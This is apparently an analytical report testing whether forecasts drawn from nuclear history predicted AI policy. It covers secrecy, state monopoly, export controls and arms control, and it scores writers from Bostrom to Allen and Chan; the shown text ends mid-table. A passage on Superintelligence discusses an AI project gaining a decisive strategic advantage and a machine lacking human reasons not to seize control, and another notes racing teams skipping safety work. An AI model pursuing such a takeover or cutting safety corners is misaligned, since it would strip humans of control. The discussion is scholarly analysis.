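# How well the nuclear analogy predicted AI policy, and where it failed

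## What happened with nuclear technology, and how to test a forecast drawn from it

The nuclear analogy uses the history of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy to make predictions, explanations or proposals about artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts and officials relied on it between about 2014 and 2020, when AI was improving quickly and governments had barely begun to regulate it. They had reason to, since nuclear fission also had civilian and military uses, rival powers also raced to master it, and its misuse could kill on an enormous scale. The comparison has stayed popular. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

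Some people who used the analogy expected AI to follow the nuclear pattern of secrecy, state control, restricted exports and eventually arms control. Others used the same history to show where AI would differ. Many of the doubters preferred to compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one used across the whole economy. By December 2026 enough had happened to check both camps' forecasts. Checking them takes some knowledge of what governments did with nuclear technology, which was slower and messier than inventing the bomb and then controlling it.

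### Secrecy

The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, which the Army ran under heavy secrecy during the war. Even before the project began, the physicist Leo Szilard had urged colleagues to withhold fission research, with mixed results. After the war, Congress wrote the secrecy into law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the programme and the information about it under a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members.

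The law's key term, "restricted data", covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the materials for them, and using those materials to generate power. Such data was restricted from the start unless the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm, whereas ordinary classification requires an official to decide that something is secret. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. Congress also barred any exchange about industrial uses with other nations, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. According to a history of classification hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, the law was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information.

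The main secrets had already gone. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a 1944 internal history in which officials wrongly claimed that no substantial amount of information had got out. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the Army machinist David Greenglass were all spying at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the public learned of a fourth spy there, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a device much like the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki four years earlier. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, a Los Alamos publication, credits the spies with enabling that success. That may be a little strong, because the Soviet Union had capable physicists of its own and the US government had published a general account of the project, the Smyth Report, within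 days of Hiroshima. Spying probably saved the Soviet programme time and false starts, but it is harder to argue that there would have been no Soviet bomb without it.

Someone forecasting AI policy from the nuclear record would therefore expect governments to classify a powerful technology, and would separately expect that classification to fail against a determined rival within a few years.

### State monopoly

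The 1946 Act gave the government exclusive ownership or control of nuclear technology and its essential materials, a state monopoly about as complete as any market economy has seen in peacetime. The Commission became the owner of all fissionable material (material whose atoms can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), including any that private researchers might lawfully produce later. It paid compensation and could let others keep the material, but nobody else could hold title to it. It also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Congress revoked patents on inventions useful solely for producing the material or for atomic weapons. Private parties needed a licence to transfer mined uranium ore, unless the amount was trivial.

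The monopoly was on ownership, and the Commission hired private contractors on a large scale to run its plants. Congress later narrowed the monopoly with a second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, which let private companies build and own reactors under licence, and a 1964 law that let them own the fuel. The government kept ownership of the weapons.

The usual measure of US government investment in nuclear weapons is their share of the federal budget. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study from Harvard's Belfer Center comparing AI with four earlier military technologies, put that share at 11% from 1940 to 1996. The figure comes from a four-year project at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz 1998), by the project's director, put the spending at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars, more than the government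 spent on anything except non-nuclear defence and Social Security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, gives the share as "almost 11 percent" of all government spending and 29% of military spending. Some sources cite a larger total of $5.8 trillion, which includes the future costs of dismantling warheads and cleaning up waste, according to Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996*.

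The 11% reflects the cost of a Cold War arsenal far more than the cost of monopolising a technology. Most of the money went on bombers, missiles, submarines and the systems for defending and commanding them; Schwartz put the share for launching and controlling the weapons at 86%. Making the plutonium, enriched uranium and other special materials cost $165.5 billion from 1948, about 3% of the total. The 11% is also a rough estimate, because the government never tracked these costs as a whole. The total includes $1.2 trillion based on an assumption that 15% of spending on general-purpose forces was nuclear, and assuming 20% would add $400 billion.

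### Control of materials and exports

State ownership was feasible partly because the physics makes bomb material hard to produce. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a nuclear explosion, and only 0.72% uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically almost identical, so engineers have to separate them using a 1.3% difference in atomic mass. They turn the uranium into a gas and either push it through thousands of porous barriers or spin it in chains of very fast centrifuges. Each stage slightly raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium with a share of 20% or more is in principle usable in a bomb, though designers want over 90%. The other route is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, and chemists then have to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

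Both routes are difficult and expensive, and a bomb requires one of them, so the National Research Council's *Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) calls these materials a "limiting factor" for any state or group that wants the weapon. Inspectors can also weigh the materials, which helps because the stock sets a rough ceiling on the number of bombs. They count the stock in "significant quantities", the approximate amounts at which nobody can rule out a bomb: 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. At the end of 2003 the world held roughly 1,900 tonnes of each material, or about 75,000 significant quantities of the uranium and more than 200,000 of the plutonium.

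The enrichment bottleneck does not cleanly separate civilian programs from weapons programs. Civilian power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and reaching that level takes more than half of the separation work needed for weapons. A country with a civilian enrichment plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than the percentages suggest. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that nuclear technology did not come with a clear natural line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She writes that most proliferation crises centered on disagreement about where the line was.

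Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check for diversion to weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed the agency in December 1953. Its checks, called safeguards, include inspections, remote monitoring and seals on equipment and containers.

Trade controls came later still, after India used imports obtained for civilian purposes to set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in May 1974. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978 and added a list of dual-use goods, meaning goods with nuclear and ordinary uses, in 1992. The guidelines require buyers to have IAEA safeguards in place where the goods end up, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. French diplomats at first objected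 that limits on sensitive exports put Washington on "dangerous ground", but France joined after assurances from Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, according to papers in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. Each member government still applies the guidelines through its own licensing system. In 2008 the group opened the way to civil nuclear trade with India.

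### Arms control

The first attempt at international control was also the most ambitious. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, endorsed a plan that owed much to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. An international authority would own and run the dangerous parts of atomic energy worldwide, leaving little in national hands to inspect. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 with a major addition, punishment for violators that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons before setting up controls, the reverse of Baruch's order.

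That question of sequence was the main obstacle. The United States would not give up its bombs before controls were working, and the Soviet Union would not accept controls that bypassed its veto while the Americans still had bombs. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any inclination to move in six months of debate. Soviet cables show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, though inside the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* does not read this as a wish for a deal, since he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for Baruch's proposals, with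 the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan was dead.

What followed took decades, as the dates show.

| Year | Event | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | US Atomic Energy Act; UN vote on the Baruch Plan | 1 |
| 1949 | First Soviet test | 4 |
| 1957 | Governments found the IAEA | 12 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 18 |
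| 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | 25 |
| 1972 | First US-Soviet limits on strategic weapons | 27 |
| 1978 | First Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | 33 |

The 1963 treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests. Testing had peaked in 1962, when the United States set off 96 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union 79, by Schwartz's count. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries without the bomb agreed not to acquire it in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The 1972 agreements capped missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Before any of these agreements, the American stockpile had grown from about 1,400 bombs in 1953 to more than 24,000 in 1961, also by Schwartz's count.

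Hatz reports one explanation, from Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), for why the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed. Baruch's plan looked to Moscow like a way of locking in an American lead, whereas by the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small. If that is right, the order of events matters a good deal for AI. National control took a year, but the rivals agreed to limits only after both had built very large arsenals.

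### Scoring the forecasts

Writers on AI have taken all kinds of claims from this history, and many that look like predictions are something else. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A proposal is a claim about what somebody ought to do. Baruch's plan was a proposal, and its defeat tells us nothing about his foresight; a commentator who wrote in 1946 that Moscow would accept it would have made a forecast, and a bad one. A warning is a claim that something bad will happen if people carry on, or if they take some step. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, gave one in October 1946 when he said that the atomic bombs of one side might meet atomic bombs on the other. The United States kept its bombs, and three years later he was right. (He had the advantage of belonging to the government that was building them.)

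Warnings are hard to score because people may heed them. If people change course and the harm never comes, the warning has not failed. A warning should be scored only if people ignored it or took the step it warned about. Proposals should not be scored, though many contain a forecast. Someone who recommends controlling AI chips as governments control uranium is usually also predicting that the controls would work, and that prediction can be wrong.

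For each claim, the scorer needs the author, the date and the exact wording. The author matters because officials can bring about what they predict. The date matters because predicting export controls after a government has announced them earns no credit. The wording matters because some claims are nearly impossible to get wrong, such as Molotov's that Soviet bombs "may" appear. A writer who said "will" and gave a date could more easily be wrong.

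Each claim gets one of four verdicts, as of December 2026. It is borne out if events matched its wording, and partly borne out if they matched a substantial part of it, or matched it only in some countries or for a limited time. It has failed if its deadline passed or its conditions were met and something else happened. Otherwise it is untested. Many arms control claims will be untested because nuclear arms control developed slowly, as the table of dates shows. A 2017 prediction that AI would follow the nuclear path to a treaty has had nine years, and the IAEA did not yet exist nine years after Hiroshima.

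A forecast can come true without being evidence for the analogy behind it, if a rival analogy leads to the same forecast. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS in July 2018, called AI "more akin to electricity or the combustion engine than a particular weapon". Someone who thinks in nuclear terms might predict that armed forces will adopt AI, but so would someone who prefers the electricity comparison, because armed forces adopted electricity and engines too. That outcome would not favor either analogy. A discriminating forecast follows from one analogy and contradicts its rival. An example is the forecast that governments will own the most capable AI systems and forbid private ownership, as Congress did with fissionable material in 1946, since the electricity comparison would suggest the opposite.

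Suppose the nuclear camp gives government ownership by a certain date an 80% chance and the electricity camp gives it 10% (both numbers are invented). If it happens, the odds in favour of the nuclear comparison rise by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. If it does not, they fall by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. Both camps might give military adoption a 95% chance, in which case the ratio is one and the odds would not change, even if the forecast had seemed impressive.

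Nuclear history can supply a precedent for almost anything. It includes strict secrecy laws and major leaks, a state monopoly followed by private reactors, a failed plan for world control and a treaty that most countries joined. After the event, a defender of the analogy can always find an episode that fits. A test therefore has to credit only lessons that named authors drew in advance. If one author's lesson proves right, the opposite lesson that another author drew from the same history has to count as a failed forecast.

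## 2014 to 2016: the first uses of atomic history in thinking about AI

The first people to use atomic history in thinking about AI were mostly worried about hypothetical machines that would outperform humans at nearly everything. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a tweet that called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom thought true AI might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. These warnings imply little about what governments will do. Writers who went further into the history were generally looking for advice, but they also made a few forecasts.

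### Szilard's secrecy campaign

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of superhuman AI, published a 72-page case study of Leo Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace. Szilard was a natural subject because he foresaw the danger of nuclear weapons eleven years before anyone built one and tried to do something about it, which is roughly how people who worry about AI see their own position. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the aim was to check whether the usual story about Szilard was true and whether it held lessons for AI.

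Doubts about AI safety work prompted the project. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists the features that made the work look unpromising: the problem is new, few eminent scientists are concerned, the prediction is complicated, the remedy is useful for little else, there is no chance to learn by trial and error, and work starts fifteen years or more ahead of the danger. Very few successful efforts to head off a danger have these features. That could mean that efforts like this usually fail, which would be bad news for AI safety, or only that people rarely make them. AI Impacts judged Szilard's case "a reasonably good example" of such an effort.

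Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Grace found it unclear whether Szilard wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and concluded that the patent did neither. The historian Alex Wellerstein was more definite in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, where he told Grace he thought Szilard wanted British officials to fund the research and never expected a patent to stop the Germans. The officials had reason not to fund it, because nobody had discovered fission yet and the patent claimed only that a chain reaction could follow if some nuclear reaction took in one neutron and gave out more than one. Szilard was also wrong about what the reaction would be, and planned to start looking with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table.

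This should make readers a little wary of a popular anecdote. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* includes a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who answered people who saw no risk from AI for centuries by recalling the physicist Ernest Rutherford. Rutherford confidently dismissed atomic energy in September 1933, about a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. He was wrong, but nobody found the reaction that Szilard needed for another five years, and until then the evidence favoured the sceptics.

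The discovery of fission in late 1938 changed that. Szilard cabled colleagues to ask them not to publish on chain reactions, and meanwhile ran an experiment that showed fission released additional neutrons. He persuaded scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark to keep quiet, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused. Joliot-Curie published an average of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the accepted figure is now 2.5) and commented that chain reactions seemed possible. According to MIRI's summary, that publication led to nuclear weapons programmes in several countries.

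Grace concluded that the campaign kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have mattered little because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. The letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to an advisory committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Wellerstein credits the acceleration to British scientists, who concluded in 1941 that the United States could build a bomb. The chairman of the American committee did not pass on their report, and an emissary eventually crossed the Atlantic to find out what had happened to it.

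Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign more important than the patent or the letter because it had effects even after it failed. It got physicists used to screening papers for security, and between 1939 and 1943 that practice gradually became ordinary military secrecy. The people who built the system expected it to be temporary.

The voluntary stage ended because one group did not hold back its research, though scientists in three other countries did. A reader could fairly predict from this that AI developers would hold back their research only until a serious competitor declined to, and that lasting secrecy would need a government. MIRI's summary does not include this forecast, so nobody can be credited with it. One case is also weak evidence, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), who later studied the bomb's development with AI in mind, warned that the same process might not turn out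 the same way twice.

### *Superintelligence* and the American monopoly

Bostrom was more interested in the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. Much of *Superintelligence* concerns the possibility that one project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. That project might then create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The American monopoly was the obvious precedent, and Bostrom thought the United States might have been able to form a singleton, either by threatening to attack any country that tried to build a bomb or by trading its monopoly for a strong world authority. He treated the Baruch Plan as an attempt at the second course, and thought it failed because Stalin expected the Soviet Union to be outvoted at the United Nations.

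That is a fair summary of the veto problem, though it gives less weight to the dispute over whether disarmament or controls should come first. The American nuclear monopoly is also an odd precedent for a takeover, since the United States had the chance and did not take it. Bostrom's answer was that human organisations have many reasons to hold back, such as doubt, internal disagreement and the cost of the attempt, and a machine might have none of them. The bomb supports his argument better as an example of a sudden leap. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, noted that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. The expectation that the first superhuman AI will give its owner a decisive advantage depends on a similar leap.

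In the book, Bostrom also expected states to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to superintelligence, and thought a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. Brian Tomasik (2013), a researcher who studied long-term risks, had already seen a "decent chance" that governments would build human-level AI first. He feared an arms race, and worried that talking about it too openly would speed it up.

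Bostrom's forecast closely follows the pattern of 1946, so it is a good test of the nuclear comparison. But its condition makes it hard to disprove. If a government leaves a leading company alone, a defender can always reply that officials did not yet believe the company was close.

### Openness and the race

In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that intended to share its work freely so that no single group would control advanced AI. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) with a story about the bomb. In it, the elites of the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons, so they invent a kind that anyone can build without uranium from the parts of a Model T engine, and post the instructions to every household. A badly built bomb destroys one hemisphere, and the other is destroyed within a week. Alexander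 concluded that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should".

The story works only if AI would go from weak to superhuman very quickly and would be hard to control. Alexander believed both and said that OpenAI's approach made more sense without them. The real history he cited is milder than the story. The United States had a monopoly, mostly failed to press its advantage and let the Soviet Union steal the plans, and he thought things had since turned out "pretty okay". He took this to show that the world can survive a period with a single owner, though an opponent could use the same history to argue that it can survive several.

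Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, issued by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2016, was the most careful treatment of the question. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely, much of which Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already doing. He thought more openness would be good in the short term, because more people could use the technology at little cost. Over a longer period firms might invest less in ideas they could not own, but he still guessed that a laboratory choosing to be more open would speed up progress and do some good.

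Bostrom worried about the final stretch before superhuman AI. If everybody has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, and more of them end up near the front. A developer with a long lead can stop to make its system safe, but one in a close race may not be able to. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip it. A safety measure that makes the system a hundred times slower creates the same problem. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) had modeled such a race with simple mathematics. In the model, more teams, more enmity between them, or better information about one another's capabilities could increase the danger.

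Openness also affects who wins, and Bostrom thinks the effect depends on whether hardware or ideas are scarce. If hardware is the bottleneck, influence over the future should follow existing wealth and state power, because money buys computing power, many countries have some of it, and governments can control it to a degree. If ideas are the bottleneck and enough hardware already exists for whoever finds the last missing insight, a small group might win, and openness makes that more likely.

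He illustrated the second case with a toy model. Suppose that building the AI takes *k* key ideas and that each arrives independently at a rate of *r* per researcher-year. A person working alone for *y* years finds any given idea with probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and finds all of them with probability p^k. A team of *n* people who share everything works *n* times as fast, so its chance of finding any given idea is

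q = 1 − e^(−rny)

and its chance of finding all of them is q^k. The team is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

Bostrom gave no numbers. If, for illustration, *r* = 0.01, *y* = 10 and *n* = 100, then *p* is about 0.095 and *q* is about 0.99995. The team is almost certain to succeed whether the AI needs one idea or five, but the lone researcher's chance of success falls sharply with each additional idea.

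| Ideas needed (k) | Lone researcher's chance | Team's advantage, (q/p)^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | about 10 |
| 2 | 0.91% | about 110 |
| 3 | 0.086% | about 1,160 |
| 5 | 0.00078% | about 128,000 |

Publication lowers *k* for everybody. If others have already published four of the five ideas, the team's advantage over a lone researcher falls from about 128,000 to about 10. If a hundred people work separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 1 in 1,300 when all five ideas remain to be found, but exactly the same as the team's when only one remains. This is why Bostrom thought that a group's odds would rise roughly in line with its size under openness, and much faster than its size under secrecy.

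Bostrom called the model "too simple to be realistic". It treats all ideas as equally hard and leaves out hardware and the coordination problems of large teams. The omission of hardware matters most, because Bostrom did not know which bottleneck would apply and so called the overall effect on existing powers ambiguous. The bomb was closer to the hardware case. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that the secret lay mainly in the details of construction and manufacture, and that sharing the science revealed little.

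Bostrom also qualified the forecast about nationalisation in the paper. He thought openness about what AI systems can do would make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see when and where to step in. He expected openness about science and code to make it less likely, because the work would spread across many groups and countries and leave less to seize.

Bostrom advised sharing safety methods, goals and plans. He thought publishing technical work might also be harmless early on if a project could stop before the final stage, which is more or less what OpenAI later did. But he recognized that a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has made no credible promise to share. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued for finer distinctions within technical work. She considered papers less dangerous than code because it is hard to reconstruct a system from a paper. She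 also suggested that a developer could publish the code that defines a system's objective and withhold the code that pursues it.

Very little of Bostrom's reasoning here starts from nuclear history. If events bear it out, he deserves credit, but it would be only weak evidence that the nuclear analogy predicts well.

### Autonomous weapons

A few months before Alexander's thought experiment about a bomb without uranium, a large group of AI researchers had made a similar point about real weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), announced at an AI conference on 28 July, concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet certain criteria. The signatories thought such systems were feasible within years, and noted that others had called them the third revolution in warfare,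 after gunpowder and nuclear arms. The 20,171 signatories listed in a copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) include 2,981 AI and robotics researchers. Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Stuart Russell all signed.

The signatories thought a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. Their main forecast was that these weapons would then become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they "require no costly or hard ...", so all significant military powers would mass-produce them cheaply, and the weapons would eventually reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

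This is a sound forecast of how the weapons would spread, but it departs from the nuclear pattern, so if it proved right it would count against the analogy. It gives much less support to the proposed ban, because nuclear inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and the signatories had just explained that autonomous weapons would give inspectors nothing comparable. Their main precedents were the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and the bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space, all weapons that most states could do without. The main question was whether armed forces would feel the same about cheap autonomous drones, and the letter contains little argument on it beyond the observation that most AI researchers did not want to build them. Frank Sauer's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) later made a fuller case for a ban, as diplomats in Geneva discussed the weapons.

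In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (2016), Edward Geist argued that the race was already well under way because armed forces had been involved in AI research throughout its history. He also thought the campaign had too narrow a focus, because some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not involve choosing or attacking targets. His 2015 review of Bostrom's book, available online from Transcend Media Service as *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, dismissed superintelligence as technically implausible but raised concerns about American drones that hunt submarines. Such drones are dangerous because countries rely on hidden submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

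Geist wanted to manage the race. He proposed that AI researchers develop a security culture, monitor new weapons and hold "Track II" talks, which are unofficial discussions between experts from rival countries, to lay the groundwork for later treaties. His plan was less demanding than Szilard's because researchers could keep publishing, and one refusal would not wreck it. It would also achieve less by itself, because unofficial talks restrain nobody until governments act on them.

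The forecast in Geist's title has held up better than the hope of preventing a race. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. By December 2026 there was still no treaty on autonomous weapons. Geist's forecast came true as worded, but it was fairly safe because he believed the race had already started. His plan for managing the race was a proposal, so this report does not score it.

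## 2017 to 2018: forecasts of AI policy built on nuclear precedent

The writers of 2014 to 2016 mostly borrowed single episodes from atomic history. In July 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan took a more systematic approach in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, the Belfer Center study that contains the 11% estimate for nuclear weapons' share of the federal budget. They wrote it at the request of Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds speculative research for the US intelligence agencies. They examined how the US government had managed four earlier technologies (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology), drew lessons from each and asked what would apply to AI.

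Allen and Chan considered nearer-term technologies than Bostrom did. Simonite (2017), in *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes*, highlighted drones as agile as birds, robot hackers and realistic fake video. Allen and Chan thought such technologies could affect war and international relations as much as nuclear weapons had. This claim shows how important they expected AI to be, but it is little help in predicting what governments would do. Their comparison of the technologies themselves is more useful for that.

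### Why AI looked like a possible worst case

"Artificial Intelligence and National Security" (2017) compared technologies on five dimensions: destructive potential, cost, complexity, overlap between military and civilian uses, and the difficulty of monitoring other countries' activities. Governments can most easily manage a technology that is expensive, complicated, purely military and easy to monitor, because few others can acquire it and those that do can be identified.

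Of the four technologies Allen and Chan compared, nuclear weapons are the most destructive but not the hardest to control. The plants that make bomb material are large enough for inspectors to look for, and the main complication is that nuclear technology also supplies civilian power. Aircraft are also expensive and hard to build, and an air force is difficult to hide, but civil and military aviation share much of their technology. After the Second World War, the British government let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied them to power the MiG-15 fighters that fought American pilots over Korea. Allen and Chan used the episode to argue that governments must restrain commerce in a technology as well as promote it.

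Hacking tools cost little, can be copied perfectly and run on ordinary computers, but they have done far less damage than bombs. A government often learns what tools a rival has only after the rival uses them. An engineered disease could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, and could be made with the same equipment as vaccines. The Soviet Union ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for years after it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Allen and Chan thought falling costs had helped lead the United States to stop developing biological weapons and give them up, because a cheap means of mass killing helps weak countries more than one that already has a nuclear arsenal.

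Allen and Chan called AI a possible worst case because it might be difficult on all five dimensions. They expected it to be highly destructive, at least by making autonomous weapons and espionage much more effective. Most advances would also have civilian uses. Leading-edge research would be costly and hard, but using the results might be cheap and easy, and outsiders would see little of the work.

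The weak point in this argument is that the five bad marks may not all apply to the same system. A program that lets a hobbyist's drone recognise faces is cheap and easy to hide, but it cannot do nearly as much damage as a nuclear weapon. A system that could do that much damage might take a large company and a lot of hardware to build. AI is a worst case only if the dangerous systems are also cheap, which could happen if costs fall quickly or if somebody steals or publishes an expensive system.

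### Allen and Chan's forecasts

Six of their claims are specific enough to check.

| Claim, July 2017 | Does it follow the nuclear pattern? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will consider measures as radical as those of the early nuclear age | Yes | AI advances quickly and no government seriously debates such measures |
| Nobody can prevent the spread of military uses | Yes, though the main precedent is aircraft | The major powers agree to keep AI out of their armed forces and do so |
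| Government will not dominate AI as it dominated nuclear technology | No | State laboratories or state-owned firms build the best systems |
| Capable systems may cost under $1 million, and leaked copies almost nothing | No | Useful military systems stay beyond the means of small groups |
| Development leaves few physical markers | No | Outsiders can reliably find and measure the important projects |
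| Far more actors will take part | No | A handful of states remain the only ones that matter |

Four of the six claims contradict the nuclear record, and someone who compared AI to electricity would have made the same four. Allen evidently saw no conflict between the two comparisons. A year later he was a co-author, with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, of the CNAS report that described electricity and engines as better comparisons. If the four claims come true, the credit should go to Allen and Chan for judging where the nuclear comparison would fail, and not to the comparison, because anyone who expected AI to follow the path of nuclear weapons would have got all four wrong.

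Allen and Chan's claim about radical measures does follow the nuclear pattern. In the first years after Hiroshima, the United States set up its state monopoly, offered the Baruch Plan and left the decision to launch a nuclear attack to the president alone. Allen and Chan inferred that a technology on this scale pushes officials to entertain ideas that would normally look absurd. But because they said only that governments would consider such measures, one serious official proposal would make the claim true, even if everyone else rejected it. Their claim is therefore much safer than Bostrom's forecast that states would try to nationalise advanced projects.

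They were bolder about military use, which they thought was probably impossible to stop. "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible," Allen told Simonite, adding that armed forces around the world had reached essentially that conclusion about AI. His precedent was an 1899 agreement at The Hague, in which the leading powers banned the military use of aircraft. They let the ban lapse five years later, and armed forces used aircraft to kill people in the First World War.

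The ban on aircraft is a slightly unfair test of treaties, because the powers agreed to it before anybody had flown an aeroplane. They gave up little at the time and could not learn much from it about what they would want later. Nuclear history gives more support to partial limits, since the 1963 test ban and the NPT both restrained states that kept their weapons. Allen and Chan did not deny this, and recommended that American officials study which uses of AI they should try to restrict by treaty. Their forecast therefore concerns military AI as a whole, and would not be refuted by a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, which the Future of Life Institute's signatories had requested in 2015.

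The claim about physical markers depends partly on the claim about cost. If a capable system costs under a million dollars, its builders need only a few computers, which leaves little for a satellite or an inspector to find. If it costs hundreds of millions, they need thousands of chips, a building to put them in and a large supply of electricity, all of which are quite visible. So if the cost estimate proves badly wrong for the most powerful systems, the forecast about monitoring becomes doubtful too. The claim about leaked copies does not depend on the cost of the original, because a stolen copy of a trained model costs about as much as the storage it occupies, whereas a spy who stole the plans of a bomb still had to obtain the plutonium.

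Allen and Chan gave no deadlines for these claims and qualified their cost estimate with "may". A single cheap, capable system would therefore support the estimate, even if the best systems became enormously expensive. A more informative test is whether small groups can get AI that governments would worry about.

### Hogarth's ladder

*AI Nationalism*, a June 2018 essay by the British technology investor Ian Hogarth, made much more specific predictions about what states would do than the Belfer study had a year earlier. It grew out of a talk he had been giving to researchers, investors and politicians for nine months. He held no office then, but in 2023 the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce.

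Hogarth reasoned from nuclear technology and oil, which both have civilian and military uses and changed world politics. Governments quickly became main players in both and stayed there. He pointed to America's 6,800 nuclear warheads and the 695 million barrels in its Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He expected AI to draw governments in for similar reasons, because it would create huge businesses, destroy millions of jobs and give armed forces new ways to fight. He thought it might also speed up science, so that the country ahead in AI could, for instance, be first to build a working fusion reactor.

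He listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from most to least common over the previous decade, and gave examples of most of them.

| Step | State action | Example from the essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fund research and universities | Britain's £600 million AI plan of April 2018 |
| 2 | Set standards and rules that suit the country and its firms | China's requirement to review data leaving the country |
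| 3 | Subsidise venture capital | None |
| 4 | Invest directly in key companies | China's chip fund, launched with 138 billion yuan ($21.9 billion) |
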